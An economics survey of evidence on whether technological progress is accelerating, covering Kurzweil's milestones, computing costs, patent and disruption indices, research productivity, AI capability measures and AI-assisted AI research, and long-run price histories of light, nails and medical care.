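Kurzweil supports his law with a history of turning points that runs from the first living cells to the World Wide Web. He says early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to develop, while a comparable change took a century or two by AD 1000 and only a few years by 2001. He reasons that if the pace doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

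In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added fifteen lists of milestones by different authors to show that the pattern did not come from his own choices. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred, and the gaps shrank steadily towards the present.

Many of those lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who had gathered them for his own study and who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. Modis objects that the choice of milestones is subjective and favours recent events, which people remember in much finer detail. A historian might pick three milestones from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000, and three from between 1,000 and 10,000. The oldest three will be roughly 3,000 years apart and the newest roughly 30, so the gaps shrink a hundredfold even if the true pace never changed. A historian who chose milestones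 the same way in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking towards 1900. Combining lists from fifteen authors does not remove this bias if they all share it.

Modis also found that an S-shaped curve fits the milestones at least as well as an exponential one. On the S-curve, the pace of change peaks around the end of the twentieth century and then declines. Because both curves fit, we can't tell from the milestones which is right.

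### The cost of computing

Kurzweil's figures on computing are better evidence, because anyone can rate the machines by a common standard. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and estimated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for general inflation. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The annual growth rate therefore rose from 26 percent to 41 percent and then to 100 percent, which is acceleration in the strict sense. Adjusting for inflation requires a deflator, but an error of a percentage point or two a year hardly matters at these growth rates.

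Kurzweil attributes the pattern to a succession of technologies. Each one improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and by then another is available to replace it. Computing had moved from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and he expected a sixth to follow by 2019.

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer series that starts with clerks doing sums by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he found that growth in computing power per dollar sped up sharply once, around the Second World War. In the century before, computing power per dollar had grown perhaps tenfold, or about 2 percent a year. An early version of the study estimated that it grew 55 percent a year between 1940 and 2001.

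Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, extended the series to 2014. He writes that costs fell by an average of 53 percent a year after 1940, but this cannot be literally true. At that rate, costs would have fallen by 24 powers of ten over 74 years, and his chart spans only 16. The number makes sense as growth in computing power per dollar, equivalent to costs falling by about 35 percent a year.

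| Source | Period | Growth in computing power per dollar, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1910–50 | 26 |
| | 1950–66 | 41 |
| | around 2001 | 100 |
| Nordhaus | century before the Second World War | about 2 |
| | 1940–2001 | 55 |
| | 1940–2014 | 53 |

The two averages for the years after 1940 imply growth of about 44 percent a year between 2001 and 2014. This estimate is rough because the two versions of the series use different data, but it suggests that improvement slowed. Nordhaus thought that chip speeds might have been rising more slowly in the last decade of his data, with parallel computing and better software making up the difference for many uses.

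Progress in supercomputers also slowed. He reports that the fastest ones improved by 82 percent a year between 2007 and 2016, when the fastest performed 93 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, one would have passed 10¹⁸ in 2020. Frontier, in Tennessee, became the first machine on the public ranking to pass that level in 2022.

Computing has become vastly cheaper, but more slowly than Kurzweil's accelerating curve predicted. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain, by about 2023. A leading graphics card then cost about $1,600, a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars, and performed about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second. His forecast was therefore about 240 times too high, or about 60 times too high if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI systems use.

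Some statistical evidence supports acceleration in information technology over a longer span. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined six series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, most of which begin in the nineteenth century, and could rule out a constant growth rate in all six. However, a series that speeds up only once would also fail this test, and the break that Nordhaus found in computing falls in the middle of the period.

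### Other technologies

Computing is an extreme case, and Kurzweil generalises from it to technology as a whole. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond studied a broader sample of 53 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and electronics. They assumed that each technology's cost falls at its own constant average rate, with random shocks that push it permanently off its earlier path. They then forecast the later part of each cost series using only the earlier part.

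The forecast errors were about as large as the assumption of a constant improvement rate implied. If improvement rates had generally been rising, the forecasts would have tended to overestimate costs. The rates varied widely across technologies. Solar panels became cheaper by about 10 percent a year, transistors by several times that, and many chemicals by only a few percent.

Most of the series in the sample cover only a few decades, so a slow change in the rate of improvement would be hard to detect. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies that had not clearly improved, so the sample can't show how often progress stops, as it did with the speed of airliners.

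Progress in a technology can also speed up temporarily. The National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, $8,000 at the start of 2012 and $500 in 2022. The cost fell by about 35 percent a year at first, then by roughly 80 percent a year for several years when laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. Since 2015 it has fallen by about 12 percent a year. A curve fitted to the data in 2012 would therefore have shown a sharp acceleration that did not last.

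Technology as a whole can accelerate even if each technology improves at a steady rate, as long as people spend a growing share of their money on the fast-improving ones. For example, if one group of products improves by 40 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent, the average weighted by spending is 2.4 percent when the fast group accounts for 1 percent of spending and 3.9 percent when it accounts for 5 percent. But rapid improvement usually lowers prices, which can reduce a product's share of spending even while people buy much more of it.

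### Breakthrough patents

Patents go back two centuries and cover almost every industry, so they avoid the problem of choosing a few technologies. Simply counting them reveals little, because most patents are worthless and changes in the law affect how many people apply. Citations from later patents help identify the important ones, but American patents did not list citations systematically until 1947.

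*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), by Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy, gets round this by comparing the text of American patents since 1840. A patent scores highly if it resembles patents from the following years much more than those from the preceding years, which suggests that it introduced something others then took up. The measure gives more weight to words that were rare in earlier patents, so the first patents to mention a new technology get credit for it even if everybody used the same words later. The highest-scoring patents count as breakthroughs.

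The resulting index rises in three waves. Electricity and transport dominate the first, in the 1880s. Chemicals and electricity dominate the second, in the 1920s and 1930s. Computers and communications dominate the third, which began in the 1980s.

The first two waves fit Gordon's account well. The third is harder to reconcile with it, because breakthroughs became more frequent while measured productivity growth was mostly weak. The statistics may miss the benefits of recent inventions, or a breakthrough in software may be worth less than one in electricity. The index can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it measures influence on later patents, not economic value. American courts also began to favor patent holders more in the 1980s and later allowed many more software patents, which would have strengthened the third wave.

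Changes in language and in the quality of the scanned text also complicate comparisons over such a long period. Researchers can correct for these changes by removing average differences between years, but the correction may also remove part of a real trend. The timing of the waves is therefore more trustworthy than their relative height. The index also provides little evidence about AI so far, because researchers need several years of later patents to score each patent.

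### Disruptive papers and patents

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a very different trend in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), which covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They asked whether later work that cites a paper also cites the paper's own sources. If it does not, the paper has apparently replaced what came before. One common version of the measure is

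disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C),

where A is the number of later works that cite only the paper, B is the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and C is the number that cite only the sources. If A is 30, B is 10 and C is 60, the score is 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1.

Average disruption fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010, with similar patterns across fields. Many readers took this as evidence that science was running out of big ideas.

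In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and co-authors traced the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no sources for a paper, B and C are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such entries are more common for older work. Holst and co-authors checked the original documents and found that most did have references, which the database had missed.

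Suppose that papers with recorded references always have an average score of 0.05, and that papers without them score 1. If the share of records lacking references falls from 40 percent in the early period to 2 percent in the later one, the average score falls by 84 percent, from 0.43 to 0.07, even though the science has not changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied that disruption still declines significantly when they exclude the faulty records. That may be right, but the original figure of 90 percent is no longer a reliable estimate of the decline. Even if the original result is correct, it describes the average paper. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. A constant supply of important discoveries would be evidence against acceleration, though it would not show a slowdown.

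### How much research each improvement takes

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb approach the question from the side of effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they define

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. Spending on laboratories and equipment therefore counts as the number of researchers it could have hired.

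Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is about 35 percent a year, continuously compounded, and the rate held for more than four decades.

| | Early 1970s | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip, % a year | 35 | 35 |
| Effective researchers (early 1970s = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Research productivity | 35 | 1.9 |

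The chip industry kept up the same rate of improvement by employing 18 times as many effective researchers. Its research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and his co-authors also found declines for crop yields and medical research, at different rates.

Technology can keep improving at a steady rate while research productivity falls. Transistor counts grew as fast in 2014 as in 1971, and their growth would have accelerated if research effort had grown faster still. But falling research productivity is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's mechanism, in which each generation of tools makes the next one easier to build. Chip designers had the fastest-improving tools in history, yet they needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to maintain the same growth rate.

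Bloom and his co-authors measure research productivity for the whole American economy by dividing TFP growth by the effective number of researchers. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 and TFP growth has fallen by a factor of about 1.8, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Unlike transistor counts, TFP depends on a price deflator, so missed quality improvements could distort this result. The table shows the size of the distortion, assuming for illustration that measured TFP growth fell from 1.8 percent to 1.0 percent a year.

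| Assumption about true growth | Then, % a year | Now, % a year | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures are correct | 1.8 | 1.0 | 41-fold |
| Growth bias of one point in both periods | 2.8 | 2.0 | 32-fold |
| Bias just large enough to hide steady growth | 1.8 | 1.8 | 23-fold |
| Bias large enough to hide strong acceleration | 1.8 | 5.0 | 8-fold |
| Research productivity has not fallen | 1.8 | 41 | none |

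Here even a constant bias changes the answer somewhat, because the calculation uses the ratio of the two growth rates. But no plausible bias comes close to removing the decline, since that would require true productivity growth of 41 percent a year.

The figure for research effort is more open to criticism. Much invention in the 1930s took place in workshops and on factory floors, where no survey counted it as research, so the rise since then is probably smaller than 23-fold. The definition of research productivity also assumes that twice as many researchers should produce twice the growth. If adding researchers leads to more duplicated work, measured productivity falls even when ideas are as plentiful as before. Despite these problems with the measure, the United States does not have enough people to multiply its number of human researchers by 23 again, which is one reason why future growth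 depends so much on whether AI can do research.

### AI capabilities

The capabilities of AI systems have clearly improved faster since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that models which took different tests can be compared on one scale. The units are arbitrary, with the scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. If scores rise twice as fast, models are improving faster at the tests, but they are not necessarily becoming useful twice as fast.

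Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, on four measures of capability. Epoch's researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the test does not rule out continuing acceleration.

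More recent data suggest that progress sped up once. In an update using September 2026 data, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The rate has been steady since then. Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026, and no public model released in the following two months beat it, though that is within the normal scatter around the trend.

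*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI research group METR, uses a more intuitive unit. It defines a model's "time horizon" as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months, or a factor of 8 a year, so the horizon's growth has accelerated too.

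Both measures rely mainly on programming, mathematics and similar work, where a computer can check the answers. This makes the work well suited to reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that developers have expanded since 2024. The fourth measure in Epoch's April study, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems and only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

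METR has also begun to test work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff. The staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement matters for choosing what to research, and progress in mathematics and code may overstate progress in it.

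### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems help to build their successors, the feedback that Kurzweil described could at last appear in the data. METR staff spent eleven weeks looking for it at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, where they interviewed employees and examined internal records, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also gives METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

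Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Reasonable changes to the analysis also produce estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reports.

The acceleration measured from public scores can depend heavily on one model. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the calculation stops twelve days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, the second figure falls to about 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a one-off jump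 with no change in pace afterwards. He argues that Anthropic's internal models, which METR included, rule this out.

The doubling in the pace of AI progress may be a one-time change at each company. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, responded to METR by looking at each company's record separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Neither company has sped up a second time. In nostalgebraist's interpretation, Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, which would explain its acceleration without AI systems doing AI research.

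The two explanations correspond to the two terms in Bloom's equation. AI agents doing more of the work would raise effective research effort, while a new source of easy gains from reinforcement learning would raise research productivity, which would probably fall again as developers used those gains up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, mostly favours the first explanation but thinks easier progress contributed. He points out that the supply of computing power has not accelerated, so if extra AI labour did double the pace, a shortage of computing for experiments cannot yet be a strict limit. It could become one later. Another doubling at either company, without a new training method to explain it, would be much stronger evidence of feedback than anything so far.

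Direct measures of research activity also show large changes, but it is hard to infer the speed of progress from them. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output at least doubled. The calculation assumes that the code is no more verbose than before and that each line is worth as much. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

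OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

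Suppose, generously, that agents could do 46 percent of all research work instantly. People would still have to do the other 54 percent, so research would go at most 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. The agents that OpenAI measured should have a smaller effect, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to deal with the failures. But the effect could be larger than the time saved suggests if cheap agents let researchers run experiments they would never have attempted by hand.

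### From one field to the whole economy

The history of computing shows that faster progress in AI does not necessarily mean faster progress in general. Around 1940, growth in computing power per dollar jumped from about 2 percent a year to more than 50 percent, a far greater acceleration than anyone has measured in AI. American productivity growth peaked in the following decades and then fell. Nordhaus's explanation is that people cannot eat electronic output, and production still needs labour, energy and materials.

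Unlike earlier computers, AI may be able to do research in other fields. If it speeds up drug discovery or battery design, an acceleration that began in software could spread. So far, the best measurements of its effect on research come from AI companies, whose experiments run on computers and often produce results within days. Crop trials take a growing season and clinical trials can take years, however quickly researchers design them.

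The method Bloom and his co-authors used could detect such a spread. The growth rate of crop yields, for example, would have to rise faster than research effort, including spending on AI. That would reverse the decline in research productivity that they found in almost every field they examined.

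## Price histories of single services: light, nails, computing and medical care

Price histories of single services can show how much improvement price indices miss. Transistor counts and patents cannot, because they measure technology without using price indices. The economist picks a service whose useful output has a fixed unit, such as an hour of light of a given brightness, and works out what that unit cost at different dates, whichever product supplied it. A conventional index tracks the prices of the products themselves, and often misses the saving when a new product replaces an old one. The gap between the growth rates of the two series is the index's bias for that service.

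### The price of light

The best-known example is by William Nordhaus, who also compiled the long series on computing costs. His *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994) traces the price of artificial light back to Babylon. He chose light because the service has stayed the same while almost everything that produces it has changed.

Nordhaus measured light in lumen-hours. A lumen is a unit of visible light output. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so it supplies about 13 lumen-hours if it burns for an hour. A typical modern bulb is almost 100 times as bright. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how Nordhaus tested some of the oldest technologies himself. He burned 20 pounds of wood and recorded the firelight with a photographer's light meter, then used the same method on a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. The fire lasted three hours, while an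 eggcup of oil burned all day and more brightly.

Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists the efficiencies he found. An open fire gives about 0.002 lumens per watt, a candle made from sperm-whale wax 0.1, an electric bulb of 1883 2.6, a filament bulb of 1990 14.2 and a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 68.3. Leaving aside the cost of the lamp,

price of light = price of energy ÷ light per unit of energy.

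If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a thousand lumen-hours cost 0.71 cents with the 1990 filament bulb and 0.15 cents with the fluorescent lamp. A household that switches pays 79 percent less for the same amount of light, but an index that follows the price of electricity does not change.

Nordhaus also expressed the price in hours of work, which avoids adjusting for inflation. The table shows how long the wages from 60 hours of work would buy as much light as a modern bulb gives. The figure for 1800 and the growth rates are calculated from his estimates.

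| Date | Source of light | Light bought by 60 hours' work | Growth since the row above, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prehistory | Wood fire | 54 minutes | |
| 1800 | Candles | 10 hours | close to 0 |
| 1900 | Carbon filament bulb | 10 days | 3 |
| 1920 | Tungsten filament bulb | 5 months | 15 |
| 1990 | Filament bulb | 10 years | 5 |
| 1992 | Compact fluorescent lamp | 52 years | one change of lamp |

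Part of the gain comes from higher wages, which reduced the hours of work needed to buy anything. Even so, the pace clearly rose around 1800. In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus called this "just an enormous change in the pace of improvement". The pace rose again with electric light and, excluding the jump in the last row, was fastest between 1900 and 1920.

The nominal price of light fell to about a three-hundredth of its 1800 level by 1992. Nordhaus found that a traditional index of light prices overstates price growth over this period by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Together, these figures imply that the traditional index rose three- to fivefold.

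A factor of 900 sounds like proof that economic statistics are worthless, but it built up over 192 years. To turn it into a yearly rate b, we solve

(1 + b)¹⁹² = 900,

which gives 3.6 percent a year. A factor of 1,600 gives 3.9 percent. An index of light prices with this bias would be badly wrong, though no worse in any one year than some of the errors in modern indices.

The estimated bias also depends on the choice of final year. Few American homes had compact fluorescent lamps in 1992, and light from a filament bulb cost about five times as much. If the comparison ended with the filament bulb of 1990, the bias would be about 3 percent a year.

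### From light to the whole economy

Light is one small service, so Nordhaus examined how similar errors for other goods and services would change the history of living standards. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, describe how he sorted consumption into three groups by how much technology had changed it. The least changed group included food eaten at home, and the most changed included transport, home entertainment and medical care. He then assumed a low and a high yearly bias for each group. Bresnahan and Gordon call this "more speculative territory", since he had measured the bias only for light.

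The table gives the results for real wages between 1800 and 1992. The last column comes from a check by the economist Charles Hulten, who projected average disposable income in 1991, about $17,200 per person, back to 1800 at each growth rate.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages | Growth, % a year | Implied bias, points a year | Income per head in 1800, in 1991 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 13-fold | 1.3 | 0 | 1,300 |
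| Low bias | 40-fold | 1.9 | 0.6 | 430 |
| High bias | 190-fold | 2.8 | 1.4 | 90 |

A difference of only 0.8 points a year between the two assumptions produces an enormous range after two centuries. Hulten's figures make the high estimate hard to believe, because Americans in 1800 were poor but not as poor as it implies. An income of $90 a year is 25 cents a day, which would buy roughly a pound of flour at 1991 prices and leave nothing for rent, fuel or clothes.

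Robert Gordon named this problem the Hulten/Brueghel paradox, after Hulten and the sixteenth-century painter of Flemish peasants. In *Apparel Prices 1914-93 and the Hulten/Brueghel Paradox*, he argues that projecting a large bias back over two or four centuries implies implausibly low past living standards. The bias for important products may therefore have been zero or even negative at some point. His evidence is the Sears hedonic index for women's dresses, which rose much faster than the consumer price index.

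Bresnahan and Gordon discuss a thought experiment that avoids measuring each product. You have $1,000 and must choose between spending it from the first Sears catalogue, of 1893, at its original prices, and spending it from the last one, of 1993. Official indices show that prices rose more than tenfold over the century. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would judge the true increase to be three-, five- or sevenfold, because the later catalogue contains so much that nobody could buy in 1893. Those answers imply an upward bias in the official indices of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year, close to Nordhaus's range. However, they are guesses about what people would say, and those people grew up with modern goods.

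### How typical is light?

Economists choose to study light and computers because their prices fell so far. Such a sample will exaggerate the average bias even if every price in it is correct. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, deliberately chose a more ordinary product. A seventeenth-century nail would be recognisable today, but how nails are made has changed completely. A blacksmith made about one nail a minute, while a worker tending modern machines produces about 3,500 a minute.

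Sichel priced a standard two-inch nail and adjusted for the shifts from hand-forged nails to nails cut from metal plate and then to wire nails. The adjustment mattered most in 1890, when his data switch to wire nails. These cost more per pound than cut nails but less per nail, because a pound contained about 150 wire nails or 85 cut nails. An index of the price per pound would therefore have risen even though builders paid less per nail. This would have been a one-time bias of less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 900 or more for light.

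The real price of nails fell about tenfold between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century. From 1792 to 1930 it fell by 1.6 percent a year, with the fastest declines between the early 1820s and 1860 and between the early 1880s and 1930. Cheaper iron and steel helped, but most of the decline came from productivity growth in nail-making, which contributed 2.6 percentage points a year to the decline in the first of those periods and 2.3 in the second.

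After the 1930s, the real price of nails rose. Measured productivity in nail-making even fell, although the machines kept getting faster. Sichel suspects that the series no longer tracks the same product. From the 1950s, imports took over the market for basic nails, American factories moved to special types, and the official data covered what those factories made. Between 1974 and 2018, real import prices for a category that included nails fell by nearly 60 percent. Nail guns also complicate comparisons over time. In Sichel's example, buying and installing a nail costs 7.7 cents with a hammer but 3.6 cents with a nail gun, although nails for the gun cost twice as much. Builders need installed nails, so the price of an installed nail is arguably the better measure, and it has risen much less than the price of nails.

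Americans spent about 0.4 percent of GDP on nails in 1810, slightly more than the 0.3 percent that households spent on computers in 2019. An economist in 1860 could reasonably have cited nails as an example of astonishing progress. By 2017, spending on nails had fallen below 0.01 percent of GDP.

Light's share of household budgets has also fallen, though estimates disagree about how much. Econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) puts it at about 4 percent of a middle-class urban household's income in 1800 and less than 1 percent in the 1990s. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites research by Jeff Tsao and co-workers, who think the world has spent a constant 0.72 percent of GDP on light for 300 years. British data support a decline. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, light in the United Kingdom in 2000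 cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and use per head was 6,500 times as high. Spending per head therefore roughly doubled in real terms while GDP per head rose 15-fold, so light's share of GDP fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level.

If light makes up 4 percent of household consumption, a bias of 3.7 percentage points a year in its price lowers measured consumption growth by about 0.15 points a year. If its share is 0.72 percent, the reduction is less than 0.03 points. Even a bias this large therefore has little effect on total measured growth unless many other products have similar errors, and the evidence from nails and dresses suggests that some do not.

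People also value extra light less as they get more of it. The first lamp in a dark house lets people read or sew after sunset, while the twentieth may light an empty corridor. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that our great-grandparents would think most modern uses of light wasteful. The total benefit can still be very large, because the early uses are worth far more than the last ones, but a household that uses thousands of times as much light does not get thousands of times as much benefit from it.

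In principle, a price index gives light less weight as households run out of valuable uses for it. But it is hard to decide whose tastes the index should use. Bresnahan and Gordon give the example of the car, which is worth a great deal to someone in a suburb without shops but would have been worth less to someone in 1890 who lived within walking distance of work and shops. Judging old prices by present tastes therefore tends to overstate the gain from new goods, especially over long periods.

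### Pricing health instead of hospital days

Patients want health, but hospitals charge for days in bed, operations and drugs. *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (Cutler, McClellan, Newhouse and colleagues, 1998) compares two price indexes for heart attack care between 1983 and 1994. The service price index tracks the prices of particular treatments, as the official index did, while the cost-of-living index tracks the cost of treating a heart attack, adjusted for how well patients do.

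Suppose a new treatment costs $5,000 more than the old one and gives the average patient two more months of life. If patients value a year of life at $60,000, those months are worth $10,000, so the average patient is $5,000 better off after paying the extra cost. The cost of reaching the old standard of living has therefore fallen, even though treatment is more expensive.

On this basis, the real cost of treating heart attacks fell by about 1 percent a year. In a follow-up, *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (1999), the same economists estimated that a traditional index rose about 3 percent a year faster than general inflation, while the cost-of-living index rose 1 to 2 percent a year more slowly than general inflation. The gap between the two indexes is 4 to 5 percentage points a year, larger than the bias for light. Some of this gap is unrelated to better medicine, because using up-to-date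 weights and the discounted prices that insurers actually paid removed a large part of the measured increase.

A price index for medical care depends on how much of the improvement in survival comes from medical treatment. Fewer people smoke, for example, and an index that attributes the resulting gains to hospitals will understate the price of treatment. The index also depends on the value placed on a year of life, which has no market price.

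Heart attack treatment, like lighting, improved unusually fast, so it is not representative of medical care as a whole. *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?* (Dunn, Hall and Dauda, 2022) covers medical care much more broadly. It uses more than 8,000 cost-effectiveness analyses, which compare the extra cost of a treatment with the extra health it produces, and accounts for how quickly each innovation spread. Official medical prices rose 0.53 percent a year faster than general inflation between 2000 and 2017, but the paper finds that quality-adjusted prices fell 1.33 percent a year relative to inflation.

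That is a bias of about 1.9 points a year, less than half the gap for heart attacks. The periods differ, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The estimate also depends on the method of adjusting for quality. In an earlier version of the work, Dauda, Dunn and Hall (2020) compared several methods and found that the one derived from consumer choice theory gave the most reliable results.

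### Was the bias larger in the past?

The table shows when improvement was fastest in each case. The car figures come from a study of the early American car industry by Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg, which Bresnahan and Gordon summarise.

| Service or product | Period | Average fall in real price, % a year | Fastest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1800–1992 | 4 | 1900–20 |
| Nails | 1792–1930 | 1.6 | 1821–60 and 1881–1930 |
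| Cars | 1906–40 | 5 | 1906–16 |
| Computing | 1850 to early 2000s | 17 | after 1940 |
| Heart-attack treatment | 1983–94 | 1 | no breakdown by period |
| Medical care | 2000–17 | 1.3 | no breakdown by period |

Outside computing, the fastest improvements with known dates came before 1940. This fits Gordon's thesis that the greatest inventions are in the past, but six cases chosen for other reasons cannot establish it.

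Fast improvement does not necessarily mean a large bias in the price index, because statisticians can capture some of it. The price of light fell partly because electricity became cheaper, which a conventional index records, and partly because lamps became more efficient, which it misses. Efficiency grew by about 4 percent a year between the whale-wax candle of 1800 and the electric bulb of 1883, but by only 1.6 percent a year between the bulbs of 1883 and 1990. By this rough measure, the bias for light was larger in the nineteenth century than during most of the twentieth, until fluorescent lamps reached homes.

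Gordon's work on durable goods is the best evidence that uses the same method over several periods. In *Introduction and Summary of Findings*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, Gordon (1990) reports new price indices built from more than 25,000 prices in Sears catalogues, consumer magazines, government records and guides to second-hand values. He treated two machines as equivalent if they would earn their owner the same revenue after running costs. A jet that burned less fuel therefore counted as better, even if it carried the same number of passengers.

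From 1947 to 1983, the official price index for business equipment rose 2.9 percentage points a year faster than his, and the one for consumer durables rose 1.5 points a year faster. The table gives the gaps by period, where a positive number means that official figures overstated inflation.

| Bias, points a year | 1947–60 | 1960–73 | 1973–83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All business equipment | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
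| Aircraft | 12.7 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Office and computing machinery | 3.9 | 16.6 | 6.8 |
| Cars bought by businesses | 5.0 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| Consumer durables | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The overall bias halved. Gordon attributes this to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which made few quality adjustments before 1960 and became more systematic afterwards. The official index for diesel engines more than doubled between 1947 and 1972, while the leading manufacturer's own price lists showed no change. Electronics later introduced new errors. Between 1969 and 1975, the official index for electronic calculators fell by about half, but Gordon estimates that their price dropped at least tenfold.

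Correcting these errors does little to explain why productivity growth slowed after 1973. The new indices raise the growth of private output by 0.23 percentage points a year before 1973 and 0.26 after. They raise capital's contribution to growth by even more, so estimated TFP growth falls by 0.19 points before 1973 and 0.09 after. The slowdown shrinks from 1.61 points to 1.51, so the errors account for about 6% of it.

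Gordon's indices leave out nondurable goods, services and buildings. They cover 77 percent of business equipment by value but only half of consumer durables. For the other half, he assumed the official figures were right. The bias among the consumer durables he examined was therefore roughly twice the figure in the table, or about 4 points a year in 1947–60 and 2 points in 1973–83.

Later evidence suggests the decline did not continue. In *Measuring the Growth from Better and Better Goods* (2004), the economist Mark Bils studied cars, televisions and other consumer electronics using the data behind the American consumer price index. Buyers moved to new models even when these cost more, which implies the new models were better by more than the difference in price. Bils concluded that the quality of durables had improved by at least 5.8 percent a year since 1988, more than double the rate implied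 by official figures. The bias would then be at least 2.9 points a year, higher than Gordon's adjusted figure for 1973–83. The difference may come from the methods, since Bils inferred quality from buyers' choices while Gordon mostly compared products directly.

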